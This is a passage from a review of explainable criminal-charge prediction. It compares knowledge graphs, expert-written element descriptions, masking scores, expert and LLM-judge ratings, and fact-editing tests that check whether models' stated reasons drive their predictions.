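In *Knowledge-aware Method for Confusing Charge Prediction*, Cheng, Bi and colleagues (2020) took descriptions of 435 charges from a Chinese legal website, so they did not have to define attributes by hand, a step they criticise in Hu and colleagues' method. Descriptions can easily be wrong, however. The paper identifies the critical difference between theft and robbery as whether the defendant intended to harm the victim. But a robber who threatens a shopkeeper without intending to hurt anyone still takes the money by coercion, which is enough for robbery under Article 263.

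Li and colleagues built a knowledge graph, a network in which charges are the nodes and elements are the links between them. The graph reduces each charge to the features that separate it from its neighbours. Theft involves no violence, forcible seizure involves violence against property, robbery involves violence against people, and fraud involves a deception. Their system, FWGB, turns this graph into a list of keywords for each charge. It collects candidate words from past cases and keeps a word w if its average similarity to the charge's elements exceeds a threshold:

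average of sim(w, r) over all elements r > η

An extra term in the loss trains the model to give these keywords high attention weights. The training data had 80 theft cases for every forcible seizure case. On a balanced test of 1,000 cases for each of the four charges, FWGB raised the macro-F1 of Electra, a language model trained on legal text, from 0.881 to 0.924. The gain was smaller in a second test on four drug charges, from 0.928 to 0.956.

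The graph seems to help, but it makes the highlights harder to interpret. FWGB is trained to highlight words that fit the legal elements, so the match isn't independent evidence that the model reasoned from those elements. Keywords also leave out the surrounding grammar, and "violence" appears in "without violence" too. One passage in the paper even lists "violence against people" among the elements of forcible seizure, the opposite of the paper's own definition. This is probably an error in the text, but the same error in the graph would train the model to look for the wrong facts.

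In *JUREX-4E*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had experts write much fuller descriptions for a knowledge base covering the four elements of 155 common charges, averaging 472.5 words per charge. The annotators, who had all passed the national legal examination, worked for seven months. They started with the statute, then added official judicial interpretations, court cases and academic writing. Of these sources, only the statute and the judicial interpretations have legal force in China, and the others serve as references.

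For comparison, Liu and colleagues gave a language model the statute articles and a definition of each element, and asked it to write the descriptions. Its descriptions averaged 115 words. Most of the difference in length was in the conduct element, where the experts wrote about 343 words and the model about 48. Legal experts then rated both versions for six complicated crimes on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the expert descriptions an average of 4.60 and the model's 3.96. The gap was widest for completeness and coverage of the situations that matter most in practice.

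The expert descriptions improved predictions only slightly. Liu and colleagues gave a model the facts of a case and the elements of the charges it might confuse, such as fraud and extortion. The expert descriptions raised average accuracy by 0.65 points and average F1 by 0.70 points. The test did not include robbery and forcible seizure, where a fuller description of "violence" might have helped more. A model may also have enough information about common charges to choose correctly without the extra detail, though a reader could still want that detail in an explanation.

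### What counts as violence

The robbery entry in JUREX-4E shows how much explanation one statutory word can need. The annotators first read "violence" as the use of physical force or power. They then decided that force against property could count, because Article 289 punishes the ringleaders of a mob as robbers if the mob destroys or seizes property.

The annotators next turned to cases, including one in which a defendant lured a victim into a room, locked the door and took 170,000 yuan. The court held that locking the door was violence because it was enough to suppress resistance, even though it did not endanger the victim's safety. Finally, the annotators recorded a dispute among scholars. Under what Liu and colleagues call the main view, the violence must be serious enough to endanger life or health, while other scholars accept any force that affects the victim's body.

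These readings are hard to reconcile. The locked-room case would not count as violence under the main scholarly view, although the court called it violence. A lawyer could also object that Article 289 is a special rule for mobs and is irrelevant to ordinary robbery. If force against property were always enough, tearing off a necklace would also be robbery, and forcible seizure would cover almost nothing. A system that receives the whole entry still has to choose between these readings, and its explanation should include which one it chose.

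"Relatively large amount" is easier because each province has a figure for it that a program can look up. But the program also needs the actual amount in the case, which some of the systems described earlier delete. Terms such as "violence" have no figure, and their meaning comes largely from court decisions.

### Building definitions from past judgments

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, tried to automate the interpretation of vague legal terms because experts cannot easily keep up with thousands of new judgments. One example is "dwelling" in the theft article. A thief who enters a dwelling commits an offence even if the amount stolen is small, but the article does not specify whether a tent, a motorhome or a school dormitory is a dwelling.

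Their system, ATRIE, searches a database of Chinese judgments from 1985 to 2021 for those that cite the article and use the exact term in the section giving the court's reasons. A language model keeps the judgments that discuss the term in detail, extracts the relevant sentences, and notes whether the court applied the term. Courts applied it more than ten times as often as they rejected it, so the system drops many of the positive cases to balance the set. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese language model, then writes an interpretation of the term with a general analysis, examples of courts applying and rejecting it, and advice on how judges can use their discretion.

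Luo and colleagues tested the interpretations on 16 vague terms, with an average of 166 new cases for each. A model received the facts of a case and an interpretation, and had to decide whether the term applied. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B:

| Interpretation given to the model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.614 |
| Official judicial interpretation | 72.1% | 0.665 |
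| Written by legal professionals | 72.1% | 0.653 |
| Written by a language model without cases | 72.4% | 0.672 |
| Written by ATRIE from past judgments | 75.0% | 0.709 |

ATRIE ranked first, but the task remained hard. The term applied in about 67% of the test cases, so a system could reach that accuracy by always answering yes. Most of ATRIE's advantage seems to come from the concrete examples in its interpretations. Removing them lowered macro-F1 by about 3.5 points, while removing the general analysis lowered it by less than half a point.

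In one test case, a man paid for sex at a woman's home and then stole property from her. The court did not treat the home as a dwelling because it saw it as a place of prostitution rather than of family life. Without an interpretation, the model classified the home as a dwelling because it was a private living space. With ATRIE's interpretation, it agreed with the court and gave similar reasons. A critic might reasonably prefer the first answer, since a person who works at home still lives there. The test measures agreement with past courts, which can differ from a sound reading of the statute.

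Two legal experts also rated the interpretations on a scale from 1 to 10. ATRIE averaged 7.21, slightly above the 7.02 for texts by legal professionals. It scored higher on comprehensiveness and readability but lower on accuracy, with 7.18 against 7.68. Accuracy should matter more than readability for a criminal charge, so the higher average is a weak reason to prefer ATRIE. Luo and colleagues suggest that experts could revise its drafts, which seems a better use for it. The method also needs plenty of published judgments, and there would be fewer of these for a new offence or a term that courts rarely discuss.

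### Disputed evidence, intent and missing elements

Even a perfect definition of "violence" cannot establish whether the defendant hit anyone. Suppose the second necklace victim testifies to a beating, and the defendant testifies that the victim fell. The charge depends on whom the court believes. A matching system normally receives a description in which someone has already settled that question. Li and colleagues, for example, trained FWGB on documents from a prosecution website, so "beat the victim" may be only the prosecution's version. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* reports that prediction models tend to treat that version as objective truth.

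Intent is difficult because the description may not mention it, as in the case of Hu and the wooden cushion, so someone has to infer it. The JUREX-4E annotators treated the words "violence" and "coercion" in the robbery article as signs that the offence is intentional. That is a sensible way to read a statute, but it does not prove what a particular defendant wanted. The man in the dormitory might have attacked the victim to keep the phones, to escape or because of an old quarrel. The first two purposes make the theft punishable as robbery under Article 269, while the third could lead to separate charges of theft and intentional injury. A system can label his attack "violence" in all three cases, so the label alone cannot justify the choice of charge.

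A system also can't be relied on to check a condition missing from its list. A list of offence elements may leave out self-defence, for example. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Guilt* that legal language models lack the three-stage reasoning needed to predict that a defendant is innocent. The defendant's age can also change the result, but it is not among Hu and colleagues' ten attributes. A 15-year-old who pulls off a necklace is too young to be guilty of forcible seizure, but one who beats the victim to get it can be guilty of robbery.

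## Comparing explanations with expert judgement

A system can go through every element on its list and still give bad reasons, so researchers also need to grade the reasons. They can compare an explanation with a lawyer's reference text, ask lawyers to rate it, or have a language model rate it instead (an LLM judge). These methods mostly measure plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers can hide parts of the input and measure how the prediction changes. The four methods often rank the same systems differently.

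### Overlap with a reference text

The method that takes the least effort is to count the words that an explanation shares with a reference. ROUGE-L, a common score, is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. It combines the share of the explanation and the share of the reference that this series covers.

This method can score a wrong explanation above a correct one. In the case of the wallet on the bus, suppose the reference is "A meant to return the wallet". The sentence "A meant to keep the wallet" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83, although it suggests that an innocent passenger may be a thief. "The passenger left the bus to give it back" is correct but scores 0.13. Other scores, such as BERTScore, give credit for synonyms because they compare vectors instead of exact words. But "return" and "keep"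 appear in similar sentences, so their vectors may also be close, and the wrong sentence may still score high.

*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) compares overlap scores with the opinions of practising lawyers. Its system predicts whether an Indian court will grant or dismiss an appeal, and explains the result under fixed headings such as the facts, the applicable law and the reasoning. Three advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four language models on a scale from 1 to 5. "Linking" means how well the explanation connects the facts to the predicted outcome. BLEU, another overlap score, counts short sequences of shared words. Both overlap scores here are percentages from the larger of two test sets.

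| Model | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.4 | 3.2 | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.8 | 2.7 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 3.1 | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 7.1 | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |

Qwen2.5-7B had the highest overlap scores but the lowest rating for linking. The advocates agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa between 0.63 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

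However, the advocates were rating explanations for an easier task than charge prediction. Vichara's input is the record of the appeal, including the ruling of the court whose decision it predicts, and the system extracts that ruling before answering. Its explanations are therefore closer to summaries of a judgment. The linking score also doesn't depend on whether the prediction was right, so a well-argued explanation of the wrong outcome could get a 5.

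In *NyayaRAG*, Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between overlap scores and expert ratings. They had Llama-3.1 8B explain the outcomes of Indian Supreme Court appeals and varied the legal material it received. The overlap score, ROUGE-L, stayed between 0.15 and 0.17, but the average rating from legal experts ranged from 3.9 to 5.5 out of 10.

The explanations rated highest were generated from a summary of the whole case together with the relevant statutes. But the instructions for that summary also asked for the court's decision, which again gave the model a large advantage. When the model received only the facts, as in charge prediction, the average rating was about 4.5. Adding statutes and precedents to the facts lowered it to about 4. This may be because a small model handles long inputs badly, but it suggests that more legal material doesn't always produce better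 reasons.

### Scores from masking the input

Masking tests whether the highlighted passages, called the rationale, affect the model's prediction. The researcher runs the model on the full text, on the rationale alone, on the text without the rationale, and on blank text. Each run gives a value p, the model's confidence in the charge or other outcome it predicted from the full text.

Sufficiency measures how much of that confidence remains when the model has only the rationale:

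sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale))

Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses without the rationale:

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(rest))

These numbers are hard to compare across cases, because a model may be fairly confident even when it has no text at all. The normalized versions correct for this. They use the sufficiency of a blank text, B, as a baseline:

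B = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(blank))

normalized sufficiency = (sufficiency − B) / (1 − B)

normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / (1 − B)

Suppose a model is 0.9 confident of robbery on the full text, 0.8 on the rationale alone, 0.6 without the rationale, and 0.5 on blank text. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.9, and B is 1 − (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6, so normalized sufficiency is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.75. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and dividing this by 0.4 also gives 0.75. The full text raises the model's confidence by 0.4 over blank text. The model keeps three quarters of that gain when given only the rationale and loses three quarters of it when the rationale is removed.

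A rationale can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a description mentions a beating twice and the system highlights only one mention, the rationale may be sufficient, but its comprehensiveness will be low because the rest of the text still mentions the beating.

Both measures also depend on the length of the rationale. A system that highlighted the whole description would score a perfect 1 on both, but the reader would learn nothing from it. Text with passages removed is also unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's confidence may change for reasons that have little to do with the missing facts. Neither formula takes the law into account, so if a model predicts theft because the owner was out, a rationale that highlights the owner's absence can score very well.

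### Ten human-rights cases

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, January 2026) compares masking scores with a lawyer's judgement. The study covers human-rights violations, not criminal charges. It used a model, LEGAL-BERT, to predict from the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases whether the court would find a violation, with an F1 of 0.77.

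The team then extracted rationales with two methods. MaRC learns which parts of a text it can hide without changing the prediction, and keeps the rest as the rationale. ISR scores the importance of words in several ways and, for each case, chooses the passages whose removal changes the model's output most.

| Rationale | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | Cases failing both of the expert's tests |
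|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not rated |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

For the expert tests, the team chose ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One lawyer, Expert A, knew the outcomes and marked the facts that supported them. Another lawyer, Expert B, received only the rationales from Expert A, MaRC and ISR, and judged whether the passages in each set, taken together, supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one had occurred.

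MaRC had the best masking scores of all the methods in the study, but seven of its ten rationales failed both tests, mainly because Expert B often couldn't understand them. One ISR rationale, for a case about an eviction in Moscow, included the pieces "agreement . 7 . on" and "000 . 8 . on 28". Expert B described the set as just random words.

Even MaRC's more readable excerpts could omit the important fact. In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, a father wanted Hungarian authorities to return his children to Spain. The case description states that their mother went to Hungary with the children. MaRC kept the part about her going to Hungary but cut "with the children", the fact that gave rise to the case. Expert A marked whole passages that included those words. Across the ten cases, Expert A's rationales were also shorter, totalling 3,959 tokens (words or parts of words) against MaRC's 5,183, so lack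 of space doesn't explain the omission.

The result shows that a lawyer could not use most of these rationales, but it is weaker evidence that the model relied on the wrong facts. LEGAL-BERT may have responded to a relevant passage that the extraction method then cut into pieces, and the test doesn't distinguish between these two failures. Namazov and colleagues allowed ISR rationales as short as five tokens, which made fragments likely. Systems that select whole sentences or grammatical phrases, like some of those described earlier for Chinese cases, would avoid some of this fragmentation.

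The sample of ten cases is also very small. MaRC and ISR differ by only two cases, which is too few to show that lawyers would find MaRC better. The team had good reason to stop at ten, since the expert work cost thousands of euros.

The masking scores are also open to question, because which method appears most faithful could depend on the test. In a further test, the team removed the same share of important words for each method, retrained the model and measured how far its performance fell. Plain attention weights did best, and ISR did better than MaRC.

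### Ratings of fit with the statute

*PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, August 2026) is much closer to charge prediction. Its dataset has 1,623 criminal cases from the Supreme Court of India, and the task is to predict which of seven sections of the Indian Penal Code apply. The sections cover murder, rape, rioting, cheating, destroying evidence, cruelty to a married woman and criminal intimidation. Legal experts marked 7,450 passages that justify applying these sections. The dataset includes only cases in which the court upheld the section, so it can't be used to test how well a system explains an acquittal.

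Four language models predicted the sections and explained their choices. Experts then rated 49 explanations from each model on a scale from 0 to 4. A 4 means the explanation directly and completely supports the predicted section, and a 0 means the explanation is irrelevant to the section or contradicts it.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Explanations rated 4 | Explanations rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
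| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 3.91 | 47 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 3.83 | 46 | 1 |
| Claude | 0.14 | 3.51 | 43 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.21 | 3.16 | 38 | 10 |

Llama ranked second on overlap and last in the experts' scores. However, some of its zeros are for cases in which it gave no explanation, so its average reflects both poor and missing explanations.

The scale measures only whether an explanation fits the section that the model predicted, so the excellent ratings do not show that the predicted sections are correct or that the explanations cover every element. GPT-4's macro-F1 for the predictions was 0.75, so it made a fair number of mistakes, and an explanation that fits a wrong prediction can still be rated highly.

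In one example from the error analysis, GPT-4 correctly predicted rioting but gave a poor reason. It highlighted a scuffle that broke out when outsiders arrived after a heated exchange at a hospital. The experts instead marked a passage in which the appellant led a group to the hospital, assaulted the chief medical officer and threatened other staff. In Indian law, rioting requires an unlawful assembly of at least five people who use force for a common purpose, so a scuffle alone is not enough.

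Even the experts' passage is open to dispute. It describes a "bunch of hooligans" without giving their number, and it comes from the medical officer's report, which the appellant called false. A complete explanation would have to mention both points.

Some of the published ratings are hard to understand. A senior legal expert checked a sample of explanations, and these are among the results:

- For destroying evidence, a sentence about claimants seeking 12% additional compensation in a land case got a 4.
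- For criminal intimidation, a sentence about a man who took out a revolver and threatened to kill the complainant unless he withdrew his complaint got a 2.
- For rape, a doctor's opinion that a woman was "possibly raped" got a 4.

The land sentence has nothing to do with destroying evidence, so its rating is probably an error in the table or the data. The revolver sentence describes intimidation very directly. The doctor's opinion does not identify an attacker, and "possibly" falls well short of proof. A few odd ratings would not change the averages much, but nearly every explanation is rated at the top of the scale, so the differences between the best models depend on only a few ratings.

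### A score for each step

A more detailed rating can give credit for a correct result and still mark down the argument behind it. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, has ten scores, including one for the correctness of the result and another for subsumption, the matching of facts to legal rules.

Kang and colleagues applied the same idea to the four reasoning steps that their JPO models write out for Chinese criminal cases. In a study from August 2026, three legal experts rated each step as satisfactory or unsatisfactory in 800 cases. The texts came from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The experts did not know which version had written which text, and the versions appeared in a random order for each case.

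| Version of the model | Facts | Articles | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before legal training | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| After training on example reasoning | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| After the full JPO training | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The experts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.73. This is the strongest expert study of the group because it has the most cases and makes a direct comparison on the same cases. A smaller pilot, with one reviewer and 400 cases, gave similar scores for the two trained versions.

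The charge score is probably the most interesting one for explanations. The JPO model's F1 for charges was 0.928 on the full test set, which has almost all single-charge cases, but the experts accepted its reasoning about the charge in only 77% of cases. If the 800 cases were typical, the model predicted the right charge but gave poor reasoning for it in at least 15% of them, and a test of the charge alone would count these as successes.

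The separate averages also don't show how many explanations were satisfactory at all four steps. With scores of 0.88, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.70, that share could be anywhere from 16% to 70%, depending on whether the failures fell in the same cases. A prosecutor reading the whole explanation would care more about that share than about the average for any one step. A single yes or no per step also doesn't distinguish a charge step that omits intent from one that mentions a knife absent from the case facts.

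Kang and colleagues also used the ratings to check the automatic consistency scores from their training. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64 to 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So the scores are useful for comparing many explanations, but they would be wrong for plenty of individual ones.

### Language models as judges

Expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers want to use LLM judges. Namazov and colleagues tested three, Llama-3.1 70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Gemma-2 27B, on the 30 sets of rationales that Expert B had rated. Each judge answered the questions about support and sufficiency, and the team measured its agreement with Expert B.

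| Judge | Kappa for sufficiency | Kappa for support |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.03 | −0.23 |

Agreement was weak at best, and Gemma's was worse than chance. The figures are also very uncertain because there were only 30 sets. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.71, so its real agreement could be anywhere from almost none to quite good. Giving the judges four of Expert B's ratings as examples did not fix the weak agreement, and Llama's agreement on sufficiency fell to 0.30.

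The comparison for support is also flawed because Expert B and the judges answered different questions. Expert B decided whether the passages supported the finding of a violation, while the judges' prompt defined support as a connection between the article and the facts of the case. Passages about a long court case may show that the right to a fair trial applies without showing that anyone violated it. Some of the disagreement on support may therefore come from the different instructions.

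All three judges are also old models, and results with newer ones are mixed. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Korean lawyers and LLM judges checked whether a model's reasoning covered each issue in a case and reached the right conclusion on it. GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers to a significant degree, while weaker open models did not. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of the Polish exam for members of the National Appeal Chamber, found that an LLM judge's grades differed substantially from human examiners' grades. The LLM judges in the Korean study had a list of specific issues to check, which probably made their task easier than grading a whole exam answer.

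The Indian appeals study gives some support for using LLM judges to compare systems. Nigam and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade explanations from 1 to 10, and its average scores ranked the different inputs in nearly the same order as the experts' averages. It graded more harshly than the experts, usually by about one point. But agreement between averages does not show that the judge and the experts agreed about any particular explanation, which is what a lawyer checking a single case would need.

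Kang and colleagues worried that their automatic scores might reward the model simply for following its four-step format, so they also had GPT-5.2 rate 500 explanations for legal soundness, factual grounding and coherence, with instructions that did not mention the format. The JPO version of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, averaged 3.90 out of 5, against 3.14 for the version trained only on example reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a second judge, ranked the systems in the same order.

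This is useful evidence that the improvement went beyond format. It doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 can replace the three experts, because the experts rated a different, larger model. GPT-5.2 might prefer JPO's explanations for the same reasons as the experts, or because those explanations are fuller and better organized.

### Why experts disagree

An LLM judge can only be as good as the expert ratings it is meant to reproduce, and experts often disagree. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human-rights law to highlight the facts that supported their predictions in 40 cases. Many cases involved several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gave 76 case-article pairs. Agreement between the specialists' highlights, measured by kappa, averaged 0.24 and never exceeded 0.56.

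The specialists disagreed partly because they were told which article the applicant relied on, but not always which part of it or whether it was the main complaint. Article 6, for example, protects several rights, and a fact that matters for one may be irrelevant to another. One specialist also marked more text than the other, averaging 485 words per combination against 373. Better instructions would probably remove some of this disagreement, but the Convention's wording is deliberately abstract, and two careful lawyers can read it differently.

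A Thai study shows how a single unclear grading rule can divide experts. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners grade the same 15 bar-exam answers on civil and commercial law. The examiners agreed well on ten answers. The other five answered a question on which some candidates reached the right result without naming the decisive section of the code. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 points out of 10 and the other two gave them between 6 and 8, and the official grading rules do not settle who was right.

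The same dispute could easily arise over a charge. Suppose an explanation gives the correct charge of robbery for a thief who hit a guard, but cites only Article 263 and not Article 269, the rule that turns such a theft into robbery. If one lawyer considered this a small omission and another thought it left out the only rule that matters, the average of their ratings would not reflect either opinion.

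LLM judges can hide this kind of disagreement. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 language models grade the same answers, and 22 of them gave the disputed answers grades close to those of the two lenient examiners. None of the 26 reproduced the strict examiner's reading. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, three leading models scored 0.77 with one another, while the three examiners scored 0.36. The models' consistency is not evidence that the lenient reading is correct. Choosing an LLM judge for its agreement with the average examiner would also lose the strict reading, which a court might adopt.

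Experts can agree, though. The three experts in the JPO study reached a kappa of 0.73, and the Korean lawyers also agreed strongly. Both studies asked raters narrow questions about one step or issue at a time. Highlighting every relevant fact in a long case leaves much more to personal judgement. By contrast, the experts who rated explanations of Indian appeals for Nigam and colleagues had agreement scores of only 0.28 to 0.51, and they agreed least on the explanations they rated worst.

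### Good writing and missing facts

Experts may also rate an explanation higher because it is well written. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) draws on psychological research showing that people tend to find easy-to-read statements truer and more useful. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that a confident tone may have a similar effect, so that raters notice fewer errors. Both papers are about texts in general, not legal explanations. Lawyers may be less easily swayed, since they regularly read confident arguments from opposing counsel.

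The legal studies do not settle whether the quality of the writing affects how experts rate the reasoning. In the Vichara ratings, GPT-4o mini came first for clarity, linking and usefulness. Its reasoning may have been better, or its clear writing may have raised the other two scores. In the human-rights study, bad writing seems to have lowered the ratings, but the fragments were so broken that Expert B couldn't judge the law. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give lawyers the same legal argument in a polished version, a clumsy version, and a polished version with an error in it.

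The material an expert reads also matters. Nair and Anish gave their advocates the case document along with the explanation, so they could check the explanation against the document. Expert B saw only the rationales. Adhikary and colleagues describe giving their experts the predicted sections and the explanations, but do not mention the facts of the case.

An expert who hasn't seen the facts of a case can judge whether an explanation makes sense, but not whether it leaves out or invents facts. Suppose a system predicts theft for the passenger on the bus and writes that A picked up B's wallet, left the bus with it and did not hand it to the driver. A lawyer who read only this might well rate it highly, but one with the full description would see that A got off to look for B and that the description doesn't mention a driver.

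## Testing whether the stated reasons drive the prediction

A lawyer who has the full case description can notice that an explanation contains an invented bus driver, but can't tell whether the stated reasons influenced the model's choice of charge. Researchers can test this by fact editing. They change or delete one legally decisive fact, work out what the law now requires, and run the model again.

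The defendant who pulled a gold necklace off an unprepared victim's neck committed forcible seizure. If a researcher edits the facts so that he beat the victim first, the charge should change to robbery. If the model still predicts forcible seizure, its prediction does not depend on violence in the way the law requires, even if its original explanation emphasized the lack of injury. If the model predicts robbery, the researcher should also check whether the new explanation cites the beating. An explanation that mentions only the necklace omits the fact that changed the prediction, but a test that records only the charge would still count the result as a success.

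Unlike masking, this kind of edit leaves a readable case, and the law determines what the new answer should be. But someone with legal training has to check every edit. For example, the victim is unprepared in the original description, which may not fit a case that now begins with a beating.

### Five models and a probe

An and colleagues tested Chinese charge prediction models in this way in 2022. They trained five models on CAIL2018, to which they had added 462 cases with innocent defendants so that "innocent" was a possible answer:

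- BiLSTM, a network with attention;
- TopJudge, which predicts the charge, the article and the sentence together;
- FewShot, the model with ten yes/no attributes by Hu and colleagues;
- BERT, a general language model;
- Lawformer, the language model trained on Chinese legal cases.

The five models' accuracy ranged from 82.4% for BiLSTM to 91.0% for Lawformer. All are much older and smaller than today's leading models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. These five models also don't write reasons, so the tests could show only whether their predictions depended on the legal elements. An element-based explanation needs at least that dependence to be faithful.

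Two law graduate students labelled every sentence in 685 cases by the element it concerned. The cases covered seven charges that people often confuse. The students' agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.64.

An and colleagues first used probing to test whether the models' internal vectors contained information about the elements. They froze each trained model, took its vector for each sentence, and trained a simple classifier to predict the sentence's element from that vector. The classifier's F1 was between 0.55 and 0.61 for robbery, against 0.27 for random guessing, and between 0.73 and 0.85 for traffic accidents.

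An and colleagues concluded that the models can identify the elements. However, a version of BERT not trained on charge labels scored slightly higher on robbery than the trained version (0.64 against 0.60). General knowledge of language is often enough for this task, since anyone can see that a sentence about a car crash describes conduct and not the driver's age. A probe also shows only that the vectors contain the information, and the model may not use it to choose a charge.

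### How training creates shortcuts

Training on charges seems to have made the models slightly worse at recognizing elements. In corruption cases, the probe's precision fell from 78.1% with the untrained BERT to 68.4% with the trained one, while its recall fell only from 58.7% to 56.7%. The additional errors were mostly elements assigned to sentences that did not have them.

An and colleagues attribute this to learned shortcuts, such as Lawformer's tendency to link "did not pay back money" to the conduct element. That link is correct in most misappropriation cases, so a model that ignores whether the investigation had already started loses very little accuracy. Ordinary accuracy tests are therefore bad at finding such shortcuts.

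### Knives, batons and closed roads

For the next test, An and colleagues edited cases to fit the definition of a similar charge. They used 200 cases for each of three pairs of charges and wrote two versions of each edit, one with a common circumstance and the other with a rarer one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model still predicted the original charge, so lower is better.

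| Original charge and added fact | Charge now required | BiLSTM | TopJudge | FewShot | BERT | Lawformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcible seizure, armed with a baton | Robbery | 82.5 | 73.5 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Forcible seizure, armed with a knife | Robbery | 83.0 | 45.5 | 91.0 | 14.5 | 48.0 |
| Theft, guards hit with pepper spray | Robbery | 77.5 | 63.5 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 59.5 |
| Theft, pursuers hurt with a switchblade | Robbery | 47.0 | 36.0 | 83.5 | 26.0 | 33.5 |
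| Traffic accident, road under sewer repair | Negligent homicide | 92.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Traffic accident, road closed for construction | Negligent homicide | 89.5 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 79.5 | 97.5 |

BERT still predicted forcible seizure in 88% of cases edited to include a baton, but in only 14.5% of those edited to include a knife. An and colleagues take this as a sign that the models memorize common wording instead of learning the legal rule. A lawyer could object that the two edits are not quite equivalent, because the weapon rule in Article 267 covers lethal weapons and a baton is a less obvious example than a knife. That objection doesn't apply to the pepper spray cases, because spraying guards to escape with stolen goods is violence against people. BERT still predicted theft in 88% of those cases.

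FewShot did badly on both robbery pairs even though "violence" is one of its ten attributes. An and colleagues blame the attributes, which they consider too broad and too few. For instance, none covers whether a road was open to the public, which separates a traffic offence from negligent homicide in the last pair. Lawformer was the most accurate model overall, yet that edit almost never changed its prediction.

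The test has two weaknesses. It counts any change from the old charge as a success, so a model that switched from forcible seizure to fraud would score as well as one that switched to robbery. Even a correct switch may come from a shortcut, since BERT could have learned to associate the word "knife" with robbery, no matter who has the knife or why. A control case with a kitchen knife in the victim's shopping bag would help to check this, because the charge should stay the same.

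*J&H* (2025) tests large language models with harmless changes of this kind. Legal experts helped choose synonyms for the terms that describe the four elements, changing the wording but not the facts or the legal logic. A model that has learned the rule should still give the same answer. In another example, a model's answer changed because the text mentioned the defendant's earlier crimes, which were irrelevant to the current charge.

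### Deleting a sentence and stating an absence

In their last test, An and colleagues deleted every sentence about one element. Since the four-element theory requires all four elements, they expected the models to answer "innocent". The models usually kept the original charge instead:

| Deleted element | Lowest share of charges kept | Highest share of charges kept |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 77% (TopJudge) | 92% (Lawformer) |
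| Mental state | 67% (TopJudge) | 88% (Lawformer) |
| Object | 64% (TopJudge) | 84% (Lawformer) |
| Conduct | 57% (BiLSTM) | 71% (Lawformer) |

The models gave "innocent" a higher probability after a deletion, but the increase was rarely large enough to change the prediction. Deleting the sentences that the students had linked to the defendant's conduct had the largest effect, which makes sense because those sentences contain most of what distinguishes one charge from another. Lawformer still predicted the same charge in 71% of cases with all of them deleted.

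An and colleagues conclude that the models violate the presumption of innocence. This is partly right, but deleting a sentence about an element does not state that the element is absent. If a description omits the defendant's age, most readers will assume an adult, as An and colleagues do for the passenger with the wallet. The remaining sentences may also imply the deleted element. For example, stabbing a neighbour three times is evidence of intent, even if no sentence says what the attacker wanted.

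The models also had little chance to learn the expected answer. The training set included only half of the 462 innocent cases, and these were real innocent cases rather than guilty cases with sentences deleted from the text.

The prosecution has to prove every element, and a court should not convict if nothing in the facts supports one of them. Deleting the facts that support an element tests whether a model requires that support. An edit such as "the defendant was 13" tests whether the model changes its prediction when the facts rule an element out. A model could pass one test and fail the other, so it needs both.

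### Separate tests on newer models

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, separate the two kinds of edit. They asked Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, two fairly small open models, whether the facts establish a particular charge, which is a simpler task than predicting the charge.

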